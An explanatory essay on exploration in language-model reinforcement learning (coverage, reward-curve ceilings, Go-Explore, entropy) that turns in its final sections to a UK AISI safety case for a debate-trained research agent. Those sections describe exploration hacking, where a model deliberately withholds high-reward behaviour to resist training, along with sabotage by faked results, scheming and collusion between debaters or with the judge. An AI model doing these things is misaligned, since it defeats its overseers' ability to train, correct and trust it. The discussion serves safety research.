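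Real sampling is often much easier than that. Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths through graphs of three sizes. The KL divergence after training grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. One cause of the difference is rare responses that are missing from the model's training examples. If a response has a probability of 0.0001 in the data and a model trained on 1,000 examples gives it a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite, but the coverage profile rises by only 0.0001.

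Cross-entropy can also improve while coverage gets worse. In another of their experiments, each graph had four valid paths, and the data always used one of them. That path followed one rule in 90% of graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Working out which rule applied was too hard for the model. Coverage peaked partway through training, when the model had learned both rules about equally well. After that, cross-entropy kept falling as the model moved probability towards the more common rule.

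A simplified calculation with only two candidate paths per graph shows the conflict:

| Probability on the common / rare rule's path | Cross-entropy | Correct in one try | Correct in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |
| 99% / 1% | 0.47 | 89% | 90.8% |

The first model has the highest cross-entropy and the lowest score on a single try, but it is the best one to search. With the third model, a learner would need 100 draws on average, instead of two, to see a correct path for a graph that follows the rare rule.

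In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for a full-sized language model, OLMo-3 7B. While fine-tuning on worked examples, they stopped training on those whose loss had already fallen most, so that the remaining updates went to responses to which the model still gave low probability. On one set of programming problems, this lowered the single-try score by 1.7 points and raised pass@16 by 4.1. They then ran the same reinforcement learning on models fine-tuned with and without this change. Afterwards, the models that had started with better coverage scored up to 3.9 points higher on a single try. The gain is modest, but it supports the view that coverage predicts what reinforcement learning will achieve.

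### Proxies for a quantity nobody can compute

Chen and colleagues stress that developers generally can't estimate the coverage profile, because they have samples from the data distribution but can't compute its probabilities. Distillation is an exception, because the model learns from another model whose probabilities are available. Estimating coverage is harder for an exploration guarantee, because the target is the best policy and developers don't even have samples from it.

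They offer a tournament between saved versions of a model as a partial substitute. For each pair, a developer counts the responses in a dataset to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. Each version's score is its highest count against any rival, and the version with the lowest score wins. In the graph experiment, this method picked better models for repeated sampling than selecting for the lowest KL divergence. The tournament can show that one version has lost something another still has, but it can't show that all of them lack a certain proof method.

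Malladi and colleagues use pass@K with a large K instead. When the checker returns 1 or 0, pass@K equals the expected reward of best-of-K, so estimating it doesn't require knowing the target policy. But it can miss very rare solutions, and Qu points out that many tries also produce lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would get about 64% of them right at least once in 1,024 tries. Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a random sample of the successes and reporting how many were false.

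Even a careful measurement of pass@K gives only part of an exploration guarantee. Suppose a base model solves 85% of problems within 1,024 tries, and the trained model solves 84% on its first try. The trained model then earns almost as much reward in one try as the base model could find in 1,024. But 85% is a lower bound on what the best policy could achieve, because the base model might have solved some of the other problems if given 5,000 tries.

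### Drawing responses and scoring them

Best-of-n scores every response it draws. Foster and colleagues count the responses drawn and the responses scored separately, which is useful when scoring requires a human expert or a slow formal check. They measure coverage with the coverage coefficient, the largest probability ratio between the best policy and the base model. If the drift penalty has weight β, the coefficient is at most exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, this bound is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ for β = 0.01.

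The paper's lower bound on computation comes from a problem in which one hidden response earns a high reward. The base model rarely writes this response, and adjusting the model makes it likely only if the new parameters point in almost the right direction. An algorithm can try directions one after another, but their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. It can also keep drawing from the base model until the response appears, which takes about as many draws as the coverage coefficient. No algorithm within the paper's framework can avoid both of these searches unless it scores a large fraction of all possible responses.

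Foster and colleagues then give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scores even when it needs many draws. It assumes that d numbers, called features, describe each response, and that differences in reward are a linear function of differences in features. It has two phases:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from the base model and compute the difference between their features. If earlier pairs already give a good estimate of reward in that direction, discard the pair without scoring it. Otherwise, score both responses and keep them.
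2. Fit a linear reward model to the scored pairs. Draw more responses from the base model and accept those with a high predicted reward more often, but ignore the prediction where the kept pairs say too little about it. Score the accepted responses, refit the model and repeat.

The number of scores doesn't grow with the coverage coefficient because a space with d dimensions allows only a limited number of new directions. Once the kept pairs span the space, the algorithm can predict the reward of a response it has never scored. But it still has to draw a rare response to check whether that response's features are new, so the number of draws grows with the coefficient.

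With d = 20, R = 1 and β = ε = 0.1, the theorem gives about 40,000 scores, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the coverage coefficient is 1,000, it gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ draws. Raising the coefficient to a million multiplies the draws by 1,000 and leaves the scores at about 40,000. The final policy works by filtering the base model's output, so it may also need about as many draws as the coefficient to write one response.

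The result proves what is possible but is not a practical guide to training. Running a mathematics checker takes little compute compared with writing a long response, so using fewer scores but more draws would rarely help there. The linear assumption is also strong, since two proofs with nearly identical features may differ in a single step that makes one of them wrong. Foster and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no algorithm can both use few scores and run in a practical amount of time if it explores only with ordinary policies from the class. This rules out methods that only add an exploration bonus to the training objective, at least as general solutions.

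### Coverage can collapse during training

Best-of-n always samples from the base model, but reinforcement learning samples from a policy that changes during training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unclear. Huang and colleagues show that good initial coverage isn't enough for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on.

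Coverage can fall while reward rises. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, a second has a reward of 0.98 and a probability of 2/3, and a third has a reward of 0 and a probability of 1/6. The average reward is 0.82. REINFORCE adjusts each response's underlying score in proportion to its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average, which is 0.030 for the best response and 0.107 for the second. The second response's score rises more, and the best response's probability falls below 1/6.

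Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which this continues until the best response is exponentially unlikely, although the base model wrote it at least one time in six. REINFORCE then needs an exponential number of steps to recover, even with exact gradients. A penalty for drifting from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to permit the best policy also permits the collapse. The theorem covers tolerances of at most 1/64 of the maximum reward, so the reward lost in the meantime may be small.

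They propose resetting the penalty's reference point to the most recent policy at regular intervals. A strong penalty can then keep each round of changes small and protect coverage, while the policy still moves far from the base model over many rounds. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the number of samples and steps needed by several training methods with such resets depends on the base model's coverage. Without such a guarantee, sampling the base model shows only what training could reach, so developers would also need to check coverage during training.

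### Raising and suppressing a target

The evidence so far could reflect some other difference between strong and weak base models. Clay and colleagues tested the effect of the starting probability by changing it within the same model. In their movie-quotation task, they fine-tuned one copy of each model on data in which 20% of the examples were the target quotation and the rest were other film lines. They fine-tuned another copy to make the quotation less likely. Both copies then went through the same reinforcement learning as the unmodified model.

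| Model | Unmodified: before → after | Raised: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

All four suppressed copies started at 0.00% and stayed there. In the clearest comparison, Qwen3-8B, the unmodified model learned nothing and the raised copy learned the quotation perfectly, so neither network size nor the training method was the obstacle.

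The unmodified Qwen2-7B earned hardly any reward for about 40 training steps, then improved quickly. Clay and colleagues say that Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, failed entirely. It reached 10.0% on its final test, but its reward curve stayed flat and it never learned to produce the quotation reliably.

The starting probability alone doesn't decide the outcome. On the AIME problem, the unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, started slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate on the quotation but improved little with the plain checker. Its starting rate of 3.9% represents five successes in 128 samples, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The tasks and models also differ, so a threshold measured on one task is a poor guide to another.

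### Partial credit moves the limit

The plain checker's reward is sparse: nearly all responses receive nothing. A dense reward, such as the partial credit on the AIME problem, also gives credit to responses that get closer to the correct answer. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn the response into the target and gave a higher reward for fewer changes. With this dense reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, up from 10.0% with the sparse one, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%, up from 0.7%.

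On the AIME problem, a second language model checked each response for five steps of a correct solution. The steps were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and a correct final answer was worth 1. Later steps were worth more to keep the policy from learning only the easy ones. The answer 118, which results from counting the solution at the origin twice, received a credit of 0.6. Some of the solutions the policy learned with this reward combined steps differently from the reference derivation.

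The same network trained on the same problem reached a success rate of 92.2% with the dense reward but 10.2% with the plain checker, so the base model alone did not set the limit. The run with the plain checker ended at least 82 percentage points below what the network could reach. The dense reward made the higher rate reachable by reinforcing partly correct solutions. A claim that training has exhausted the high-reward options therefore has to specify the reward used for training as well as the base model and the number of samples.

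In Clay and colleagues' experiments, the dense reward helped models that initially produced the target 0.3% to 3.9% of the time, but no model with a measured initial rate of 0.00% learned to produce it under either reward. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a good dense reward can teach behaviour with vanishing initial probability. On the AIME problem, the suppressed copy's average dense reward rose to about 0.6, the value of completing all five steps or of answering 118. The copy relearned much of the solution but never gave the correct answer in the final test.

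*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) explains the difference between the two rewards in a simplified model where each problem has one correct response of N tokens, with k choices for each token. If the base model writes that response with probability α, training needs a number of scores that grows as 1/α. If the base model does no better than chance, α is k^−N, and in the worst case any method that scores only complete responses needs exponentially many scores in N. If the learner can check its response after every token, the number grows only in proportion to N and, at worst, k. With k = 10 and N = 20, k^N is 10²⁰, while N × k is 200.

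The saving requires a scorer that correctly marks each token as right or wrong, and an imperfect scorer can change what the policy learns. Under the character-counting reward, a response with one wrong letter in the 68-character quotation still receives a reward of about 0.985. This may be why the raised copy of Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact quotation less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

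Foster and colleagues show that scoring complete responses can sometimes be enough. If the best policy makes each token at most twice as likely as the base model does, the ratio for a whole response of 100 tokens can still be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. One version of SpannerSampling returns to partial responses and explores from there, and the number of draws it needs depends on the ratio per token instead. To do this, it learns how promising each partial response is, which again requires known features that predict this linearly.

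Whether partial credit is likely to help depends on why complete solutions are rare. Qu proposes testing each step separately, with the earlier steps filled in correctly. If a model can do every step but almost never completes the whole solution, the difficulty lies in combining the steps, and intermediate rewards or a few worked examples may be enough. If it fails at individual steps, it probably needs more training on the skills they require first.

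In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, Qu found that some models had mastered every step but still didn't improve under reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps, the same kind of reinforcement learning produced large gains. A test of the individual steps depends on dividing the solution into the right ones, however, and a model that fails it may know another way to solve the problem.

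## The view that a predictable, flattening curve is enough

Engineers who train language models often decide when to stop by looking at the reward curve, which plots average reward against compute used. A curve can flatten for many reasons, so a plateau alone is weak evidence. The case for relying on the curve is stronger when engineers can predict its later course from early training, including the level at which it flattens. They can then subtract the current reward from the predicted ceiling to estimate the most that further training would add. This uses only measurements they already make, without a table of states or an estimate of coverage.

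### The sigmoid and its ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the reward after C GPU-hours of training with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the reward at the start, and A is the ceiling that reward approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which reward has risen by half of the total gain, A − R₀. B sets how steeply the curve rises. A training recipe with a high B and a low C_mid learns quickly, but a slower recipe with a higher A eventually overtakes it.

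The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 of the problems. Every 100 training steps, they drew 16 responses to each and recorded the share that were correct.

For their largest run, they fitted the curve to measurements between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The fit gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70, with C_mid at about 10,900 GPU-hours. On this curve, training achieves 93% of the total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The remaining 2% is worth at most 0.015 in reward, even if the starting reward was zero. Measurements from the second half of the run closely followed the forecast. In three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they use 0.02 as the margin of error.

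A predictable, flattening curve is good evidence that continuing the same run would add little. Khatri and colleagues claim only that the curve is predictable for a fixed recipe, model and set of training data. They don't claim that nothing better exists, and they write that their own recipe, ScaleRL, can probably be improved.

The ceiling A also differs from J(π*). A policy that always answered correctly would score 1, since every problem has a correct answer, whereas a ceiling of 0.645 leaves more than a third of the responses wrong. A larger model trained with the same recipe had a ceiling of 0.710, so part of the shortfall comes from the network's size. The fit can't show whether the smaller network could score higher with parameters that this recipe doesn't find.

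### Ceilings that move with the recipe

The same study shows that the fitted ceiling is sometimes lower than what the same network could reach with a different training setup. In large training runs, one group of GPUs writes the responses and another computes the updates. The two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, and small errors in it can disrupt learning. When Khatri and colleagues had both groups calculate the network's final layer with 32-bit numbers, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer with the earlier setup would have forecast a ceiling of 0.52, although the same network could score 0.09 higher on the same problems.

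The loss function, which turns rewards into updates, also affected the ceiling. Training with GSPO or CISPO, two recent loss functions, reached a much higher ceiling than training with DAPO, an older one. With DAPO, the ceiling depended on the clipping threshold, which limits how far an update can push a token's probability. Raising the threshold increased the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it.

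A practitioner could reply that these were faults in immature recipes. Khatri and colleagues also started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time, training each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the variants had ceilings within the 0.02 margin, including those with the old precision or the DAPO loss. This suggests that the ceiling of a well-built recipe doesn't depend on any one of these details.

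But the ceiling of the complete recipe still moved when they changed the amount of data in each update or the permitted length of a response:

| Setting, same 8-billion-parameter model | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Standard: 768 responses per update, about 14,000 tokens each | 0.610 |
| 512 responses per update | 0.605 |
| 2,048 responses per update | 0.645 |
| Responses of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 |

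Longer responses may have a higher ceiling because they allow more possible policies, since some solutions may not fit into 14,000 tokens. Larger updates don't add possible policies, so the network could already have achieved the extra 0.035 under the standard setting. When the curve flattens also depends on the test problems. With small updates, scores on separate benchmarks stalled early while the score on the held-back problems was still rising.

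All these variants also search by sampling from the current policy and reinforcing what scores well. If a better policy depends on responses that such sampling almost never produces, every variant could miss it and still reach a similar ceiling.

### Two laws that fit the same data

The forecast ceiling also depends on which formula is fitted. Khatri and colleagues tried a power law, in which the distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute. It gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same measurements between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 hours. They reject the first value as clearly wrong because the run levelled off near 0.65, but a developer who had stopped at 50,000 hours would not have seen the second half of the run. The sigmoid has the advantage of giving 0.645 from either starting point, although their search for the best fit considered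 only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a law that has no ceiling at all:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

Here every doubling of compute adds the same amount of reward. A 14-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems, and a second copy was trained on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both laws were fitted to benchmark scores up to step 200, and both runs then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

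Up to step 200, the sigmoid and log-linear laws were often almost indistinguishable. For the mathematics run on the AIME 2024 contest, with compute measured in training steps, the sigmoid accounted for 97.9% of the variation in scores and the log-linear law for 97.6%. These fits predict scores of about 36% and 38% at step 350, but 38% and 70% at step 20,000. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the quality of the fits how much reward was left.

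When training continued, the mathematics run followed the log-linear law more closely, and its scores kept rising where the sigmoid flattens. The mixed run levelled off much as the sigmoid predicted, while the log-linear law overestimated its later scores by a growing margin. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but less reliable for coding and planning, which Khatri and colleagues had not tested in this way.

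Some of the fitted ceilings were very uncertain. For the mixed run on a coding benchmark, Cheng and colleagues got a ceiling of 0.485 when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in steps. The model scored 0.367 at step 200, so the same scores imply a remaining gain of about 12 percentage points or about one, depending on the unit of compute. For the mathematics run on MATH500, another set of problems, the ceiling was 1, the highest value the fit allowed.

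Cheng and colleagues warn that such values don't establish long-run limits. To explain why both laws fit so well, they prove that, in a simplified model with one training problem, each law closely approximates the course of training over a short enough range. Either law should therefore fit well, and only later training can tell them apart. Average scores also don't show changes in which problems a model can solve. In the same study, single-try scores often rose while pass@1024 fell.

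### Restarting from a plateau

A reward curve also flattens if the policy stops changing. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, using a common schedule that gradually reduces the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Reward levelled off, and they attribute this to the schedule rather than to a limit on what the model could learn. When they resumed training from the plateau for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, reward began to rise again.

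The share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 0.300 to 0.408. But the training reward also required the answer to appear inside a particular pair of tags or a box. On that stricter measure, the score rose from 0.050 to 0.408, while the share of correctly formatted responses rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. Better accuracy therefore accounts for about 30% of the gain in the stricter score (0.108 of 0.358), and better formatting for roughly 70%.

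The table labels the starting figures as the base model's, so they may not be the right baseline for the restart. In a separate test, the model at the end of the original run scored 0.308 ignoring format and 0.175 on the strict measure. If the restart began from there, it added about the same amount of accuracy but less formatting. The reported scores are all multiples of 1/120, and the confidence intervals in the separate test imply 120 problems. With that many problems, the gain in accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.12 and could be due to chance, but the rise in strict score from 0.175 to 0.408 is too large to be. So a good deal of reward was still available at the plateau, but most of it probably came from learning to present answers correctly.

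The number of responses per problem can also matter. *BroRL* (2025) starts from a model that had reached a plateau after 3,000 training steps with 16 responses per problem. After another 134 hours of the same training, its scores on three benchmarks were 62.0, 52.7 and 61.5. With 512 responses per problem, they were 62.9, 53.5 and 62.8 after 123 hours. This fits the calculation by Plyusov and colleagues, in which large groups are more likely to contain a rare correct method, but the difference is only about one point. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of responses per problem between 8 and 32, kept the total number of responses per update fixed, and found little effect.

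### Montezuma's Revenge

The largest known gap between a plateau and the reward available comes from an older problem, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps needed to earn the first reward: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy, and climb another ladder to a key. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that explores by occasionally taking a random action, scored 0 after 200 million frames, so any ceiling fitted to its scores would also have been 0.

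More compute did not solve the problem. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard algorithms scored 2,500 or less with up to 22 billion frames, and none completed the first level. In another game, Pitfall, they learned to stand still or pace near the start because of frequent small penalties.

Researchers then added bonuses for rarely visited states, as in UCBVI, but adapted them to a game with far too many screens to count. The best of these methods averaged about 11,500 points, and then progress slowed again.

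Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two reasons why exploration can fail. The first is detachment. Suppose a learner explores half of one maze and then wanders into another. By the time it finishes the second maze, it may have forgotten the way back to the unexplored half of the first, and it has already used up the exploration bonuses along that route. The second is derailment. To explore from a distant state, the learner must first return there, but the random actions it takes to explore can stop it from arriving. If each step has a 1% chance of a random action that ruins the attempt, only about 5% of attempts complete a sequence of 300 steps.

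Their algorithm, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring:

1. Keep an archive of the states reached so far and the best route to each. Treat two screens as the same state if they look alike when shrunk to 11 × 8 pixels in a few shades of grey.
2. Choose a state from the archive, favouring those that seem promising, such as ones with few visits.
3. Return to it by restoring a saved copy of the game, with no random actions on the way.
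4. Take random actions from there, and add any new states or better routes to the archive.

After the search, a network learns to play by imitating the best routes in a version of the game with some randomness, so that it doesn't depend on repeating one exact sequence. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, reported results from an improved version:

| Player | Score |
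|---|---|
| DQN | 0 |
| Standard algorithms, up to 22 billion frames | 2,500 or less |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Human world record | 1.2 million |
| Go-Explore, given the player's position, level and keys | 1,731,645 |

The benchmark's time limit held down even the last score, so it was not the highest an agent could reach. Without the limit, one agent often scored more than 40 million.

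"First return, then explore" reports the same pattern with a simulated robot arm that earns a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. The policy-gradient method PPO earned no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore's search found solutions for all four shelves in about 20 million frames, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. PPO's flat curve at zero therefore did not indicate how hard the reward would be for another method to find.

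Language models usually start from a much better position because the base model can already solve some of its training problems. The average reward therefore rises early, which gives researchers a curve to fit. But the average can rise smoothly while the reward on many individual problems stays at zero, and each of those problems may resemble Montezuma's Revenge. Some tasks also go from almost no successes to nearly complete success, as the movie quotation task did for one of Clay and colleagues' models.

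Part of Go-Explore would carry over easily to language models, because they can resume from any saved partial response. Deciding which partial responses count as the same state would be harder. Shrinking the screen image worked well for this in a video game, but proofs have no obvious equivalent.

### Entropy as a warning sign

Developers often watch the policy's entropy as well as its reward. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero if the model always picks the same token and 0.69 if it chooses evenly between two. It usually falls during training, so a developer might take low entropy to mean that the model has stopped exploring, and steady entropy to mean that it is still exploring.

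Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested how well entropy tracks performance by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in many different ways. These four runs are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training method | Entropy | Correct in one try | Correct within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy term added to each token's advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
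| Entropy kept near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Learning only from below-average responses | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| Learning only from above-average responses | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |

The first two runs have almost the same single-try score, although entropy is 18 times as high in the second. The third and fourth runs also have similar scores, although one has the lowest entropy and the other the highest. Across training, the correlation between entropy and single-try scores ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. Entropy was somewhat more informative about success within 64 tries, where the correlation was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks but never above 0.6.

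One reason is that entropy responds strongly to training settings. When an above-average response is rewarded, the update raises the probability of its tokens, most of which were already likely, so the distribution becomes more concentrated. Jin, Gao and colleagues show that such updates are the main cause of the fall in entropy. Raising the upper clipping threshold from 0.2 to 0.28 made entropy rise instead, but the average single-try score was about one point lower. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with 768 and 2,048 responses per update had nearly identical entropy at each step, although the run with 2,048 did much better on separate benchmarks.

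Rare behaviour also has almost no effect on entropy. A response with probability p contributes −p·log p to the entropy over whole responses. For a probability of one in a billion, that is about 0.00000002, so a model could lose the response entirely without any visible change in entropy. A model can also keep its entropy high by varying its wording while using the same method every time.

### What a flat curve supports

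A curve that follows its forecast and then flattens supports the claim that more compute will add little reward with the same model, data and recipe. That claim concerns only one search, so it is narrower than the claim that no search within the available compute would find a better policy. The curve is most convincing if the developers made the forecast before the later training, kept the learning rate constant, and found that a law without a ceiling predicted the later scores less well. It may be enough for them to decide whether to pay for another month of the same training.

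The number of training samples also limits how likely the policy can have been to try some kinds of missed behaviour. Khatri and colleagues' largest run had about 7,400 steps with 2,048 responses each, or about 15 million in total. Suppose some trick works on every problem, and the policy had a constant chance of trying it throughout the second half of the run. If that chance were above about four in ten million, the trick would have appeared at least once with 95% probability. It would need to appear more often than that for training to reinforce it reliably.

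The limit is much weaker for a solution to a single problem, because each problem gets only about 290 responses on average. The policy's chance of trying a behaviour can also fall during training, as in the coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues describe. A model could also avoid the behaviour deliberately. If it did so from the start, the curve could still match its forecast, because the early and later measurements would both miss the same reward.

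## The view that the question is whether reward is being forgone

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worry mainly that a model might deliberately avoid high-reward behaviour. They want evidence that the system "has exhausted high-reward exploration options", because their argument that it is safe fails without such evidence.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Its writers break the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a proof, an experiment or other evidence, and they list the facts that would defeat the argument. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, though several pieces of evidence are still missing. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, after which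 the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is sabotage, such as faked results.

People may be unable to judge such a paper directly, so the developers train the agent through debate. Two models argue over an answer, and a judge, who is a person or a model that imitates human judgement, picks the winner, who gets the reward. An argument six levels deep, in which each claim rests on five smaller ones, has 15,625 endpoints, but the debaters follow a single path through it and the judge rules only on the claim at the end. A good debater steers towards the opponent's weakest point, so a false step anywhere should lose the debate for the side that relies on it.

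The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in the setting where it works.

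The exploration guarantee supports the first claim. Suppose two debaters each win half the time and never mention a certain kind of statistical error. If one of them could win 80% of debates by mentioning it while the other didn't change, that debater is forgoing 0.3 in expected reward, and the pair is not at a global equilibrium. The pair may still be at a local equilibrium if mentioning the error slightly more often doesn't help. The reward curve wouldn't show this in this example, because one debater's win is the other's loss and their average reward is always 0.5.

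Buhl and colleagues get from a local to a global equilibrium in three steps. First, they point out that a computer can quickly find equilibria in a simpler kind of game, one small enough to write out as a table. They call this weak evidence that training could find the global equilibrium in realistic time. Second, they claim that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, though they call this claim "mostly a hunch". Third, the exploration guarantee is meant to rule out exploration hacking.

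This leaves it somewhat unclear how much the guarantee has to cover. If it shows only that the model isn't deliberately withholding anything, the argument still depends on the hunch, because training could have got stuck for ordinary reasons. If it shows that little reward remains for any reason, the hunch no longer matters, but the guarantee is as hard to get as the ones learning theorists seek.

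### When the policy does the exploring

UCBVI, the optimistic algorithm for tabular problems, selects what to try next by a fixed calculation. A language model in training writes its own responses, and in ordinary training nothing external forces it to try a particular one. If the model can tell that it is in training and prefers its current behaviour, that preference may affect what it tries.

In exploration hacking, a model forgoes reward deliberately. The formal definition in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) requires the model to have a latent capability to produce the high-reward behaviour, which distinguishes withholding the behaviour from being unable to produce it. The paper also reports that developers can train language models to withhold exploration and so resist reinforcement learning. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists as an open question whether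 models do this without such training.

Suppose a debater never uses a certain counterargument in 10,000 training debates. There are at least four possible reasons:

- It can't construct the counterargument at all.
- It would use the counterargument about once in 50,000 debates, and by chance hasn't yet. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 debates is about 82%.
- Training has settled on another style of argument, and small moves towards the counterargument don't raise reward.
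- It could use the counterargument in a third of its debates, but avoids it because a win would lead training to reinforce it.

Only the last is exploration hacking. More samples would probably solve the problem if the cause were bad luck, but they would do little against exploration hacking, because the model can keep avoiding the counterargument throughout training. A run of failures would then still put an upper limit on how often the model uses the counterargument in training, but it wouldn't show how often the model could use it.

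Exploration hacking also differs from reward hacking and gradient hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score through behaviour the developers don't want, and it need not do so deliberately. In gradient hacking, a model uses knowledge of how training updates work to manipulate them directly. Exploration hacking instead works through the data, as a forum post with the same title as the paper *Exploration hacking* points out. Buhl and colleagues assume that their system isn't capable enough for gradient hacking.

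### Replacing a test for scheming

A model is scheming if it pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. To rule this out directly, developers would need to define such aims and find a way to detect them. Buhl and colleagues consider scheming hard to formalise, but they argue that a developer with a mostly trusted reward can avoid the problem.

The argument starts from the second claim of the safety case, that the best-scoring policies give mostly correct answers. Suppose a debater notices a flaw in its opponent's argument and keeps quiet. If the judge would recognise the flaw, pointing it out would have earned more reward, so keeping quiet adds to the suboptimality gap. This holds whether the debater kept quiet out of loyalty to the other model, to protect a secret or for no reason. A small enough gap therefore limits how often debaters can keep quiet about such flaws, and the developers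 don't need to establish a motive.

In a comment on the forum version of the sketch, one of its authors applies the same reasoning to collusion between the debaters, and calls the absence of significant gains from further exploration "some evidence" against it. Two colluding debaters each have an opportunity to betray the other for a higher reward, so if the developers can show that no such opportunity exists, the models probably aren't colluding. The author also worries about collusion between the debaters and the judge, which the sketch hardly addresses. A colluding judge may not reward the betrayal.

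The argument has an advantage over a search for bad motives because the suboptimality gap has an agreed definition and researchers have studied it for decades. The gap is still not easy to measure. A commenter on the forum version of the sketch by Buhl and colleagues objects that a complete solution to exploration hacking would include most of the difficulty of alignment. If the model knows a password and revealing it earns reward, a policy that withholds the password is forgoing reward. A full guarantee would therefore have to ensure that the model reveals anything it knows that people can check.

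A search that doesn't know a password of ten random digits needs about five billion guesses on average to find it, while a model that knows it could write it at once. If an outside search failed, the developers would learn almost nothing about what the model was withholding. The objection therefore seems right for a guarantee that has to cover every possible secret. The commenter also thinks that handling some cases at limited levels of capability is "very doable", and the sketch assumes a system that is only slightly superhuman. How much the guarantee must cover then depends on which secrets could affect the agent's research.

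The same commenter also points out that the number of possible lines of debate grows exponentially with depth, and that more training will probably always make the debaters somewhat better. Developers would therefore need to know how close to optimal is close enough, which depends on how many mistakes they can tolerate.

### Low-stakes deployment

The fourth claim allows the system some mistakes because it works in a low-stakes setting. Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources. If they start to behave badly, developers have time to collect data and retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

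The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ is the most that the choice in any one decision can change total value, if the system behaves well in all later decisions.
- k is the delay before retraining, in number of decisions.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is for the system to lose at most O(ρk√T) in total compared with an aligned system, one that does what its developers want. The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor.

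A long-run loss can be split into losses from single decisions by comparing a series of imagined histories. In the first history, every decision is a good one. In the second, the system makes its own first decision and behaves well afterwards. In the third, it makes its own first two decisions, and so on until it makes them all. Each history differs from the previous one in one decision, so the total loss is the sum of the losses from those decisions, and training can work on each of them.

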